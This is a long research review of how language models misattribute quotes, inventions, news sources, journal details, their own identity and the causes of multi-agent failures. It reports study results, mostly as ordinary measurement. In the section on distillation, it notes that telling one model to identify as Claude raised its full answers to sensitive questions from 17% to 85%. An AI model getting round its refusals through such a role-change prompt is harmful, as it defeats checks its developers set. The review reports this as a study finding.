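Models credited White men most reliably. On the direct question, GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were about 10 points more accurate for White men than for any other group in the first dataset, and least accurate for Black women. On the indirect question without evidence, the eleven models on average omitted White men about 10 points less often than White women or Black men, and about 15 points less often than Black women. Supplying the author narrowed these differences but did not remove them. Llama-4 Maverick failed to name the right author for 15% of White men's quotes and 26% of Black women's.

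The average number of Google results containing both the exact quote and its author's name was similar across groups, and slightly higher for Black women than for White men. Berman and colleagues counted these results for 3,188 quotes to test one possible explanation, that web pages credit White men's quotes more often even when the authors are equally famous. They also counted how often each author's name appears in Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The ranking was close to the one from Google, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.77 in the two datasets.

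The groups may still differ in other ways, because the matching covers fame and the number of available quotes but not when an author lived or what they did. A nineteenth-century essayist's line may be easier to attribute than a living athlete's, even if both names get 100,000 search results, and the paper doesn't say whether White men in the dataset are more often writers. Search counts also overstate the fame of a little-known author who shares a name with a celebrity. The paper therefore gives good evidence of a gap in almost every model tested, but weaker evidence that race or gender itself causes it.

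### Inventions with several claimants

A quotation usually has one author, even if that author is hard to find, but people can genuinely disagree about who deserves credit for an invention. Italians generally credit the radio to Guglielmo Marconi, and Russians to Alexander Popov.

In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models about 21 such disputes in twelve languages. Each dispute had to involve claimants from at least two nations and have at least one peer-reviewed source on the competing claims. The team asked an open question about who invented or discovered something, and other questions that offered two names, such as Marconi and Popov, in both orders. They put each question to each model five times in June 2026 and collected 75,896 usable answers. They used language models rather than human coders to record which claimants each answer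 named, and two such checks agreed on 98.4% of those decisions.

The models named Popov in 85% of answers to questions asked in Russian, compared with 48% for the other eleven languages.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Home language | Named in home language (%) | Named in other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable-type printing | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
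| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Guglielmo Marconi | Radio | Italian | 100 | 98 |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99 | 98 |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68 | 69 |

Popov is the extreme case. Averaged over all the claimants, asking in the claimant's home language raised the chance of a mention by only about 6 points, partly because some names already appeared in nearly every answer. Asking in Romanian did not make models more likely to mention Paulescu, a Romanian scientist with a claim to the discovery of insulin.

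Guey and colleagues report an overall odds ratio of 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43). An effect of that size would raise a claimant's chance of being named from 50% to 64%. On the open questions alone, the odds ratio was 3.01. The model nearly always replied in the language of the question, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reply's.

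The models presented one person as the undisputed inventor in only 4.6% of answers. In another 34.9%, they named a main claimant but mentioned a rival or acknowledged some doubt, and in 60.5% they treated the credit as openly disputed. The 4.6% somewhat understates how often models omit rivals, because about four in five of the questions already gave two names. On open questions, which are probably closer to what people ask, the models left out every rival in 11.2% of answers.

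The rate also varied a lot between disputes. It was 23.6% for insulin, usually credited to Frederick Banting, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket, usually credited to Robert Goddard, 0.8% for radio and zero for calculus. Grok 4.3 left out all the rivals in 11.5% of its answers and GLM-5.1 in 0.7%. Answer length explains some of the difference between models, since short answers have less room for a second name.

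### Why a disputed credit is not simply an error

An attribution is only wrong if there is a fact about who did the thing. Ahmed al Ahmed disarmed the Bondi gunman, so "Edward Crabtree" is wrong in any language. For the radio, part of the disagreement is over which achievement deserves the credit, so an answer key that marked "Marconi" right and "Popov" wrong would mostly reflect its writer's view. Much of the world credits Gutenberg with printing, though Bi Sheng worked four centuries earlier. Historians of science have long noted that several people often make the same discovery independently, and that discoveries are often named after someone who wasn't first.

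Naming Popov in a Russian-language answer is not an error in itself, either. Guey and colleagues measure whether an answer mentions a claimant, not whether it calls that person the inventor, and a Russian reader may reasonably want to hear about Popov. An answer about a dispute can still be false if, for example, it credits Popov with one of Marconi's demonstrations or says that no one else has a claim. The study didn't check for the first kind of mistake, and its 4.6% is only a rough guide to the second, because an answer that names only Banting hasn't denied Paulescu's claim.

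The inconsistency between languages is easier to judge, because it doesn't require deciding who invented the radio. Two people who ask the same question in Russian and English can get different lists of inventors, and neither learns that the list depends on the language. It is unclear how far this extends, because nine of the twelve languages are European, most of the disputes concern Western science and technology, and Bi Sheng is the only Chinese claimant.

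### News excerpts and their publishers

News articles are a cleaner test, since a particular outlet published each one. In each of two tests, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism took excerpts from ten articles by each of twenty publishers and asked a chatbot with web search where the words came from. They chose excerpts whose original article appeared in the first three results of an ordinary search engine.

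The first test, reported in CJR's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024), covered only ChatGPT's search feature. Of the 200 answers, 153 were partly or wholly wrong, and ChatGPT acknowledged difficulty in only seven. An answer had to get the publisher, date and web address right, so the 153 include answers that named the right outlet but got another detail wrong. A closer measure of misattribution is the "more than a third" of answers that CJR says had incorrect citations. For example, ChatGPT credited a reader's letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to a *Time* article published ten days earlier.

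Some answers are hard to classify because the cited site did carry the text but wasn't its original source. When asked about an excerpt from a *New York Times* article on an endangered whale species, ChatGPT cited a site called DMS Retail, which had copied the whole article without credit. ChatGPT also credited an *MIT Technology Review* article to *Government Technology*, which had republished it. A reader who followed either link would find the exact words and have little reason to suspect a problem.

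The results varied between attempts. ChatGPT credited a *Washington Post* article to the *New York Times* the first time the researchers asked, and got it right the second time. OpenAI called the study "an atypical test of our product", which is partly fair, because few people paste in a passage and ask who published it. The researchers concede much the same about their later test, but point out that a traditional search engine does the task easily.

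CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes that later test, from February 2025, which put 1,600 queries to eight search tools. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries wrongly, from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Again, these are rates of wrong answers, not of misattribution. In Grok 3's answers to 200 prompts, 154 citations led to error pages. Even when Grok identified the right article and credited the right outlet, it often made up the link.

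The article gives a separate count of wrong sources for DeepSeek's tool, which misattributed 115 of 200 excerpts (57.5%). This is the clearest misattribution figure from either test, but it covers one tool in early 2025, tested once on each excerpt. The tools rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers.

Agreements between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct credit. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, even though the newspaper allowed OpenAI's search crawler and its owner, Hearst, had a content partnership with OpenAI. Perplexity Pro had access to the *Texas Tribune* through a partnership but cited republished copies for three of ten excerpts.

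### Claims credited to broadcasters

People ask chatbots what happened more often than they ask who published a sentence. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested ordinary news questions such as "Is Trump starting a trade war?" In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries collected 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated the answers.

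The raters found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, and a significant problem with sources in 31%. That 31% combines several things:

- The answer cites a real page that doesn't support the claim.
- The answer gives no source at all.
- The answer credits a named outlet, but the link goes to a different outlet or there is no link to check.

Only the last of these is close to misattribution. It affected 54% of Gemini's answers and no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Weighting these rates by the number of answers from each assistant gives between 13% and 16% of all answers, about half the headline figure for sources. This is an upper limit on misattribution, because it includes unverifiable credits that may have been correct.

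In a typical case, Gemini told a Canadian user that CBC News had linked the Los Angeles fires to climate change, but supported this with a link to NPR, the American public radio network. None of its five sources came from CBC. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis of the same fires by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Broadcasters particularly dislike this second error because it presents an expert's opinion as their own.

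The wording of the questions may have inflated Gemini's rate. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and BBC/EBU suggest that Gemini may have responded by naming the broadcaster instead of finding its articles. People who don't name a preferred outlet would probably see fewer false credits.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. This figure also combines several kinds of error. ChatGPT misattributed a quote when it credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling Ukraine's minerals deal "balanced and fair", although the article it cited attributed the words to the economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. Asked about a refuse workers' strike in Birmingham, Perplexity fabricated two quotes, which the raters couldn't find anywhere, and misquoted a third by rewording it. A companion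 toolkit from the BBC and EBU lists invented sources and inaccurate source claims as separate errors, but the main study doesn't break down the 12% or the 31% that way.

There are signs of improvement. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. Gemini's rate of source problems stayed at about 47%, while the rates for the other three assistants fell to between 10% and 15%. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), covering an EBU event that July, still used the October 2025 figures, so there may not have been a new round by then.

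### Journal articles and references

An academic reference can have a real title but the wrong authors, journal or year. To get a reference right from memory, a model has to match each detail to the right article.

*Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* describes a test from October 2025 in which Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. He asked it to guess each article's journal, year, first author's institution and number of citations. The model had no web search. Since every article was real, an answer that named another real journal was a misattribution, not an invented reference.

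GPT-4o-mini named the right journal for 32.6% of the most cited articles and 2.7% of articles that nobody had cited. It did best on *Physical Review B*, a physics journal, with 41.7% of 5,048 articles right. It credited 2,505 of the 5,048, about half, to *Physical Review Letters*, a journal from the same family, which accounts for about 85% of its errors on the set. GPT-4.1, a larger model, identified the journal for only a small majority of the most cited articles.

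Thelwall didn't ask for authors' names, so these results can't show how often a model names the wrong authors for a real title. The question about institutions comes closest. GPT-4o-mini said the first author was at the University of California, Berkeley, for 1,845 *Physical Review B* articles, and 26 of those guesses matched. For four of the other seven journals, including *PLoS One*, its most common answer was "University of XYZ", a placeholder that doesn't credit the work to anyone else.

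The instruction to guess also matters. In a pilot, Thelwall had asked the model to "report" the details, and it often left them blank. Telling it to guess replaced many of the blanks with names, most of them wrong. A request for a complete reference might have a similar effect, because the format has a place for every detail and a blank looks like a mistake.

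## Do models keep track of which AI system did what?

Models sometimes misidentify AI systems, including themselves. In 2026 tests, some models named another company as their maker, and the newest Claude and OpenAI models couldn't tell which version they were. When a team of AI agents fails at a task, a model that reads the log blames the wrong agent in roughly a fifth to a half of cases. It is unclear how often models credit one laboratory's result to another.

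### Models that name the wrong maker

Users once got Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, to say that OpenAI had developed it. When a user asked for details of its API, the interface other programs use to call a model, Spark linked to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name and attributed the answers to training data that many developers use.

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, studied such cases systematically under the name "identity confusion". They gathered questions about identity from the internet and had a language model rewrite them, producing 77 questions. Some developers seemed to have trained their models to handle the usual wording, so the rewriting included a change of language, with American models questioned in Chinese and Chinese models in English. Another language model sorted the answers.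 Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) showed identity confusion, most often by naming the wrong creator (63.13% of errors).

The 25.93% is the share of models that gave at least one confused answer. Li and colleagues stopped questioning a model after its first such answer, so they counted a model that erred once the same as one that erred every time. Their definition of confusion covers more than misattribution, including vague self-descriptions and claims to abilities that the model lacks. The paper also gives the number of affected proprietary models as two in the text but three in a table, and a list of examples wrongly gives the true identity of Seed, a ByteDance model, as Spark.

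Spark itself passed the test, answering every question about its identity with the same prepared-sounding statement that it was iFlytek Spark. iFlytek had evidently fixed the problem.

Li and colleagues also asked 208 users which tasks they would still give to a model after various errors. Summed over seven kinds of task, willingness fell by 35–41% after the different forms of identity confusion, compared with 14% after a model claimed that 3.11 is greater than 3.8. About 30% of respondents thought the most likely cause of the confusion was that the developer had plagiarised another model.

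*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named another organisation as their developer. OpenAI was the most frequent wrong answer, given by five models, followed by DeepSeek and Anthropic with four each. The 26.8% figure is close to the 2024 figure, but this is probably a coincidence because the two studies tested different models with different questions.

Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, measured how often each model gave a wrong name, under questioning designed to produce one. They wrote twelve prompts that hid a question about the model's name, maker or home country inside a story, an unrelated task or a picture. If the model dodged the question, a second model followed up as many as three times, more directly each time. A third model read the whole conversation and decided whether the tested model had identified itself correctly, wrongly, wrongly but in hedged terms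 ("if I were to guess"), or not at all. Each model went through 120 conversations, or 90 if it couldn't read images. Krishna and Jain report two rates:

$$\text{strict} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}}}{n_{\text{all}}} \qquad \text{lenient} = \frac{n_{\text{wrong}} + n_{\text{hedged}}}{n_{\text{all}}}$$

The strict rates for the 16 models ranged from 0% to 82%. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest strict rate, and its lenient rate was 96%. Qwen3.5-Plus had a strict rate of 74% and Step-3.5-Flash 66%, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast were close to zero. Someone who simply asks a chatbot for its name would see far fewer errors.

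The rates also changed quickly between versions. Kimi's strict rate dropped from 61% in K2.5 to 11% in K2.6, and Qwen's from 74% in 3.5-Plus to 14% in 3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suggest that the developers trained the newer versions more firmly on their own identity, but they did not test this.

### Whether a wrong name is evidence of copying

When a model gives another model's name as its own, people often suspect distillation, which means training one model on another's output. Text that Claude wrote may include "I'm Claude", and a new model trained on that text may repeat those words.

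In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was suspected of being distilled from another model. RedUSERS's *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (2026) describes tests of seven models by the researchers Benji Berczi and Kyuhee Kim. Kimi K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 tries without being prompted to play a role. Ten tries are very few, so the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 12% to 74%. The behaviour disappeared from 20 July, which suggests that Moonshot corrected it on its servers. Berczi and Kim concluded that the answers were consistent with a development process involving several models but did not prove distillation from any particular one.

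They also found that the name a model goes by can affect what it does. GLM 5.2, another Chinese model, fully answered 17% of a set of sensitive questions under its own name and 85% when told to identify as Claude. Qwen's and Kimi's answers hardly changed.

A wrong name is weak evidence of distillation because a model can learn one in other ways. The web is full of ChatGPT's answers and articles about ChatGPT, so a model that hasn't been firmly trained to give its own name may produce the one that most often follows a question like "Who made you?" That would explain why OpenAI tops the list in *Just Ask*, but so would developers commonly training on OpenAI's output. Some of the 11 models named more than one maker, and Baidu's ERNIE named "OpenCore AI", which is not a developer whose models others are likely to have copied.

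*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment in which some models misidentified themselves after a stage of training that used no other model's text. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model answered questions, mostly about itself, and then chose its own reward for each answer. Before this training, it always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. After 600 steps, some of the 60 runs had produced models that identified themselves as something else, from Llama-3 to "the Guardian Angel of China". The model must have encountered the name Llama before this stage.

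Li and colleagues argued in 2024 that identity confusion came from hallucination rather than copying. They compared how often each model used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, reasoning that a relabelled copy would write like the original. Versions of the same model had similar profiles, but confused models differed from the models they claimed to be. This is reasonable evidence that the confused models weren't other products under a new label. It doesn't rule out distillation, because a separate model trained on ChatGPT's answers can still have its own style. The measure was also somewhat unstable, because DeepSeek and Yi had similar profiles on one set of questions and different ones on another.

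A model giving its own name correctly is not evidence against distillation either, because developers can train it to do so or put the name in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. If Moonshot did fix Kimi K3's answer on its servers, the fix did not change the text the model had learned from.

Researchers can identify a model without using its name. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses one-word answers to requests such as "Name a color". Models mostly give the same popular answers, but each departs from them in its own consistent way. Forty answers were enough to pick the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. Of 96 commercial endpoints tested (addresses where customers can call a model), 92 matched the model the seller claimed. Of the other four, one served a substituted model, one probably used a different reasoning setting, and two remained unexplained.

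### The right family and the wrong version

Models from the largest American developers now usually name their own model family correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 about their identity. They gave the correct family name in 314 of 320 trials but never gave their exact model name. The six exceptions all came from OpenAI's two models, which gave confused answers four times and refused to answer twice. Older models that didn't reason before answering were easier to confuse.

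Newer models have the same limitation. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, without a system prompt, which model they were, and let them spread their guesses over several names. They identified their family but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, for example) or version. Claude Fable 5.2 and the lower-tier Haiku 5.5 also gave similar estimates of their own scores on an index of AI capabilities.

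Variengien then let the models search the web and run code to test themselves, but their guesses barely changed. The most useful clue they found was their knowledge cutoff, from which they inferred that they must have been released later. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes mainly from what its training text contains about earlier models. This would make sense, since most of that text predates the model's release.

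In an ordinary chat window, the system prompt usually gives the model's exact name, so users rarely see the model misidentify itself. A company that calls the model through an API may not supply the name. If the company's software then asks the model for its version and stores the answer, its records could credit or blame the wrong version for everything the model does afterwards.

### Two proofs with their makers swapped

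The self-naming tests include only questions about the model itself, so they don't show whether it can keep other systems' achievements apart. That is harder to check when two achievements are similar.

Two computer-checked proofs from the autumn of 2026 make a good example. In such a proof, a program verifies every logical step. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, dozens of AI agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, from October, describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages.

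A model might swap the two companies and credit each one with the other's real achievement. For example, it might write, "In 2026, Axiom Math's agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and Anthropic's agents did the same for the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days."

| Check on the swapped sentence | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem? | Passes | The proof is real |
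| Did dozens of agents write it in 11 days? | Passes | The number belongs to that proof |
| Does the proof-checking program accept it? | Passes | The program tests the mathematics, not the authorship |
| Has Axiom Math produced a large computer-checked proof with AI agents? | Passes | It has, of another theorem |
| Does the answer contain both companies, both theorems and both numbers? | Passes | A swap keeps every item |
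| Did Axiom Math's agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem? | Fails | The question ties the company to the theorem |
| Did Axiom Math's project take 11 days? | Fails | The question ties the company to the number |

Only the last two checks expose the error, because they test which system is paired with which achievement. As with Grok's reply about Bondi, splitting the sentence into atomic facts can lose that pairing. The first half could become four facts: Axiom Math's agents wrote a computer-checked proof, Fermat's Last Theorem has a computer-checked proof, agents wrote the Fermat proof in 11 days, and all of this happened in 2026. All four are true, so the score is 4/4. If the first fact instead reads "Axiom Math's agents wrote the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem", it fails and the score drops to 3/4, which is still fairly high for a sentence whose main point is false.

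As with the two Senators Grundy, a program that checks only whether the expected names appear would miss an answer that swapped them. It would catch an answer that credited both proofs to Anthropic, because Axiom Math's name would be missing.

A company name may also be too broad to identify which system deserves credit. The title of Anthropic's November article names Claude Fable 5.2, but that doesn't establish which version of Claude wrote a proof that Anthropic published in September. A model that has read only the title could easily credit the proof to the wrong version.

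None of the self-naming tests measures how often models make this kind of error. Researchers could measure it with false-premise questions like the one about the Heritage Foundation, such as "How many days did Axiom Math's agents need for Fermat's Last Theorem?" A model that answers "11" has accepted the false attribution. Researchers would need many such questions, swapping laboratories of different sizes, to learn whether models tend to credit the most famous laboratory.

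### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When several AI agents work together, the log normally records which agent took each step. Someone still has to work out which agent's mistake made the task fail, a problem known as failure attribution. This differs from mistaking one person for another, as when an agent emails the wrong Alex, because the agents' identities are known and only the cause of the failure is uncertain.

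*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large test of whether models keep track of which AI system did what. The dataset contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, choosing a team of agents for each question. The remaining logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose five agents have fixed jobs, such as using a web browser or reading files.

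Zhang and colleagues define the cause of a failure through a thought experiment. Let $\tau$ be the log of a run, and let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Take a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$, replace it with a correct action, keep the earlier steps and adjust the later ones. Call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is a "decisive error" if the change turns failure into success:

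$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts.

In practice, three experts judged which mistake was decisive by reading the logs, without rerunning anything. This took them about 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure about 15–30% of the cases, which the three settled by discussion.

Language models then tried the same task in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible agent and 14.2% for identifying the exact step. On the Magentic-One logs, the best step accuracy was 8.77%. Some methods did worse than random guessing. The models, which included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, are now well out of date.

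### Errors that other agents pass on

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of why the wrong agent tends to get the blame. A team of agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are farthest apart. One agent ran code that correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Quincy and Honolulu, and the mistake carried into the final answer.

From that point on, every agent that repeats "Quincy" makes a false statement, so a model that looks for false statements finds several possible sources of the error. The agent that wrote the final answer stands out most, though it may have copied its input correctly. The code also looks responsible, because the wrong answer can be traced back to its output. To find where the error began, a reader has to compare what each agent received with what it passed on.

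Long logs make this harder because the effects of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) distinguish the steps before a given step, which help to show whether it was a mistake, from the steps after it, which show what the mistake led to. A method that treats both kinds of evidence alike can confuse a cause with its consequences.

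Guo and colleagues built their method around the handoffs between agents. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on, keeping at most two likely sources per step. It then labels whether the receiving agent used each source faithfully, introduced a new error, passed on an old one, or repaired one. Finally, it reads the whole log with these labels and chooses the decisive step, which can be any step in the log.

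Most of the improvement came from the labels. Giving the model only the dependencies between steps had mixed results, but adding the labels raised step accuracy by a further 2.4–3.4 percentage points on all four sets of logs where the team tried it. In one set, the model found a new error in 70% of the handoffs it examined at the true decisive step, compared with 4% of the handoffs it examined at earlier steps.

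Many logs also omit information needed for the comparison. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the full instructions and messages it received, so an agent that ignored a correct message and one that never got it can leave identical outputs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even a developer could not reliably find the cause of the failure in at least 21% of Who&When's cases.

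The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failures with complete records. In the first three tests, the model was given the correct answer to the task. When it could navigate the complete records, it named the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, its accuracy fell to 54% for the agent and 17% for the step. Letting the model rerun parts of the task to check possible causes raised step accuracy to 33.3% and made little difference to agent accuracy. When the model had the complete records but not the correct answer, and could not rerun the task, it named the right agent 59.1% of the time and the right step 26.1% of the time.

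### How the definition of responsibility changes the answer

Chen and colleagues also define responsibility differently from Zhang and colleagues. They look for the point at which failure became inevitable, given each agent's job. If one agent invents a fact and another agent's job is to check facts, they hold the checker responsible, because the team could still have recovered until the check failed.

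In a longer version of the birthplace example, with three invented steps, a planner tells the team that there have been 40 presidents. This is wrong but harmless, because the code uses a complete list. The code returns Braintree and Honolulu. An analyst misreads Braintree as Quincy, a writer puts Quincy in the answer, and a verifier approves it.

| Rule for assigning responsibility | Responsible agent |
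|---|---|
| The first mistake of any kind | Planner |
| The earliest mistake that led to the failure | Analyst |
| The agent that wrote the wrong answer | Writer |
| The agent whose job was to catch the mistake | Verifier |

Zhang and colleagues' annotators would presumably choose the analyst, and Chen and colleagues' would choose the verifier. A model that gave the same answer in both tests would be right in one and wrong in the other. People can disagree about who was responsible even when they agree on everything that happened, as with credit for the radio.

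Zhang and colleagues' formula can be read in more than one way because it allows later steps to be adjusted "to ensure correctness". If that means making every later step correct, then fixing the planner's miscount would also turn this failure into a success, and the planner made the earliest mistake. The annotators avoided this result by looking for the most serious mistakes, but they described severity as subtle and sometimes subjective. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) notes that capable agents increasingly repair early errors, so the first error is becoming a worse guide to the decisive one.

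*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, where the run first went off course in a way that led to it, from the decisive step, which would have saved the run if corrected. The researchers treat an origin before the decisive step as compatible with the human labels, and count only an origin after it as a real disagreement.

Much of a model's measured error can come from defining the failure differently from the benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested GPT-4o on failures in which an agent left something undone. The labels marked the late step at which the agent gave up, but GPT-4o tended to choose an earlier cause. When the researchers told it which step counted, its accuracy rose to 85% on one set of logs and 31% on another. A rule that always picked the last step, without reading the logs, did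 better on both. The rule would do worse elsewhere, because this benchmark contains many omissions by design, but its results show that a high score doesn't require understanding the failure.

Some failures aren't the fault of a single agent. Two agents may each act sensibly on assumptions that contradict each other, and neither agent's log will look wrong on its own. Qiao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyMAS*, argue that methods which examine one agent at a time miss such errors. Their method first checks whether the log as a whole supports a claim such as "an agent deviated from the specified task requirements", and then identifies which agent or agents were responsible. Who&When accepts exactly one name, so it can't give credit for an answer that divides the blame.

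### Newer tests and their scores

The table gives the share of failures for which a model named the right agent and the right step. Scores from 2026 are mostly higher than those from 2025.

| Test | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results | 53.5 | 14.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9 | 30.3 |
| Guo and colleagues, average over five sets of logs | 66.8 | 57.6 |
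| Jiang and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.3 | 32.7 |
| Jiang and colleagues, specially trained model | 81.0 | 63.3 |

The rows differ in their logs, definitions and available information, so they aren't a ranking. The two rows from Jiang and colleagues are easier to compare because both models read the same logs. They suggest that a small model trained for this task can beat a much larger general one, at least on failures similar to those it trained on. The Magentic-One logs in Who&When also allow a rough comparison over time. Guo and colleagues found the right step in 31.0% of them, up from 8.77% in 2025.

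Artificial failures explain part of the rise. Human annotation is slow, so Who&When Pro (2026) uses failures produced by inserting an error into a successful run. It keeps only the runs that then failed, which left 12,326 runs from 15 agent frameworks, according to *ReCast* (2026). The label is certain in the sense that the run would have succeeded without the inserted error. But under this procedure, the agent with the inserted error always gets the blame, even if a verifier should have caught the error.

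Inserted errors also seem much easier to find. Guo and colleagues' method located 80.9% of the errors inserted into Magentic-One runs, compared with 31.0% of the errors the system made itself. Run length may partly explain the gap, since accuracy on inserted errors fell to 56.1% when the agents took more than seven steps.

The artificial logs had another weakness. Magentic-One keeps a ledger of the instructions that its lead agent gives. In 636 of 811 runs, the inserted error was the only event that differed from its ledger entry, so a program could have found it by comparing the two texts, without analysing what had gone wrong. Guo and colleagues removed the ledger before their tests, but a study that left it in would probably overstate how well its method works.

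Differences between individual models are often too small to matter. *CatchBench* (2026) scores models against the human labels in Who&When, and results on 126 cases did not clearly separate the top model from seven others.

More capable general models have not solved the problem on long tasks. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested how well six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, could find the step where a run went wrong. The best accuracy at finding the exact step was 63.2% on short scientific analyses and 26.8% on long software projects. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of 1.5 steps on the science tasks and 6.9 on the software tasks, and the worst model's average error was 14.3 steps. The models were better at recognising that a run had failed than at finding where, but each either missed many failures or flagged many successful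 runs as failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better, but agents now also take on longer tasks.

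## Where do the mix-ups come from in training data and retrieved pages?

A model trained only on true statements can still name the wrong person, because an association that appears often in its training text can override a rarer one. Models also repeat people's existing misattributions. Chatbots with web search mostly go wrong by finding nothing relevant or by answering from a page about a related but different topic.

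### A frequent association in place of a rare one

When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote the paper "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it answered "Kaplan", who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. The right answer was Yi Tay. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of overshadowing, in which a frequent association suppresses the rarer one that the prompt asked for. Here, the association between "scaling laws" and Kaplan outweighed the rest of the title.

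Several of the same researchers had described the effect a year earlier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, start from two true statements that share a condition $A$. With $B$ added, the answer is $C$, and with $D$ added, the answer is $E$. Overshadowing occurs when the model in effect ignores the added condition:

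$$p(y \mid A, D) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

If the training text links scaling laws papers with Kaplan more often than with Tay, the model answers "Kaplan" when asked who wrote Tay's paper, even if the question includes the rest of Tay's title.

Zhang and colleagues compared answers from OLMo, an open model, with counts of mentions in its public training text. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo listed two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists and none of female ones. The count of zero is doubtful, since OLMo also named Fei-Fei Li, but the imbalance is plausible.

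Khan, Yadav and colleagues' *QUENCH* (2024), a quiz test, found similar errors in a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model named the widely known Indian singer Sonu Nigam when the answer was the less famous Lucky Ali. In a sample of 100 answers, 45 confused two similar people or things from the same field, 20 were wrong in other ways and 35 were right. The sample can't be typical, because the model got about 86% of the full set right, but it suggests that a wrong name usually belongs to a similar person or thing in the same field.

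### Training models on lopsided but true data

Counting every way a large body of text might state a fact is nearly impossible, so the researchers built small training sets where they controlled the counts. They made up the facts so that the model couldn't already know them. In one set, several events took place in Dubai and one took place in Istanbul. After training, they asked the model where the Istanbul event happened and counted "Dubai" as an error.

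A model that never learned "Dubai" in the first place would make few such errors, so the researchers divide by how well it learned the popular answer:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{popular answer} \mid \text{question about the rare case})}{p(\text{popular answer} \mid \text{question about the popular case})}$$

The 2024 experiments gave these values of $R$, in percent, for the location task. The ratios compare the number of popular examples with the number of rare ones.

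| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 70.5 |
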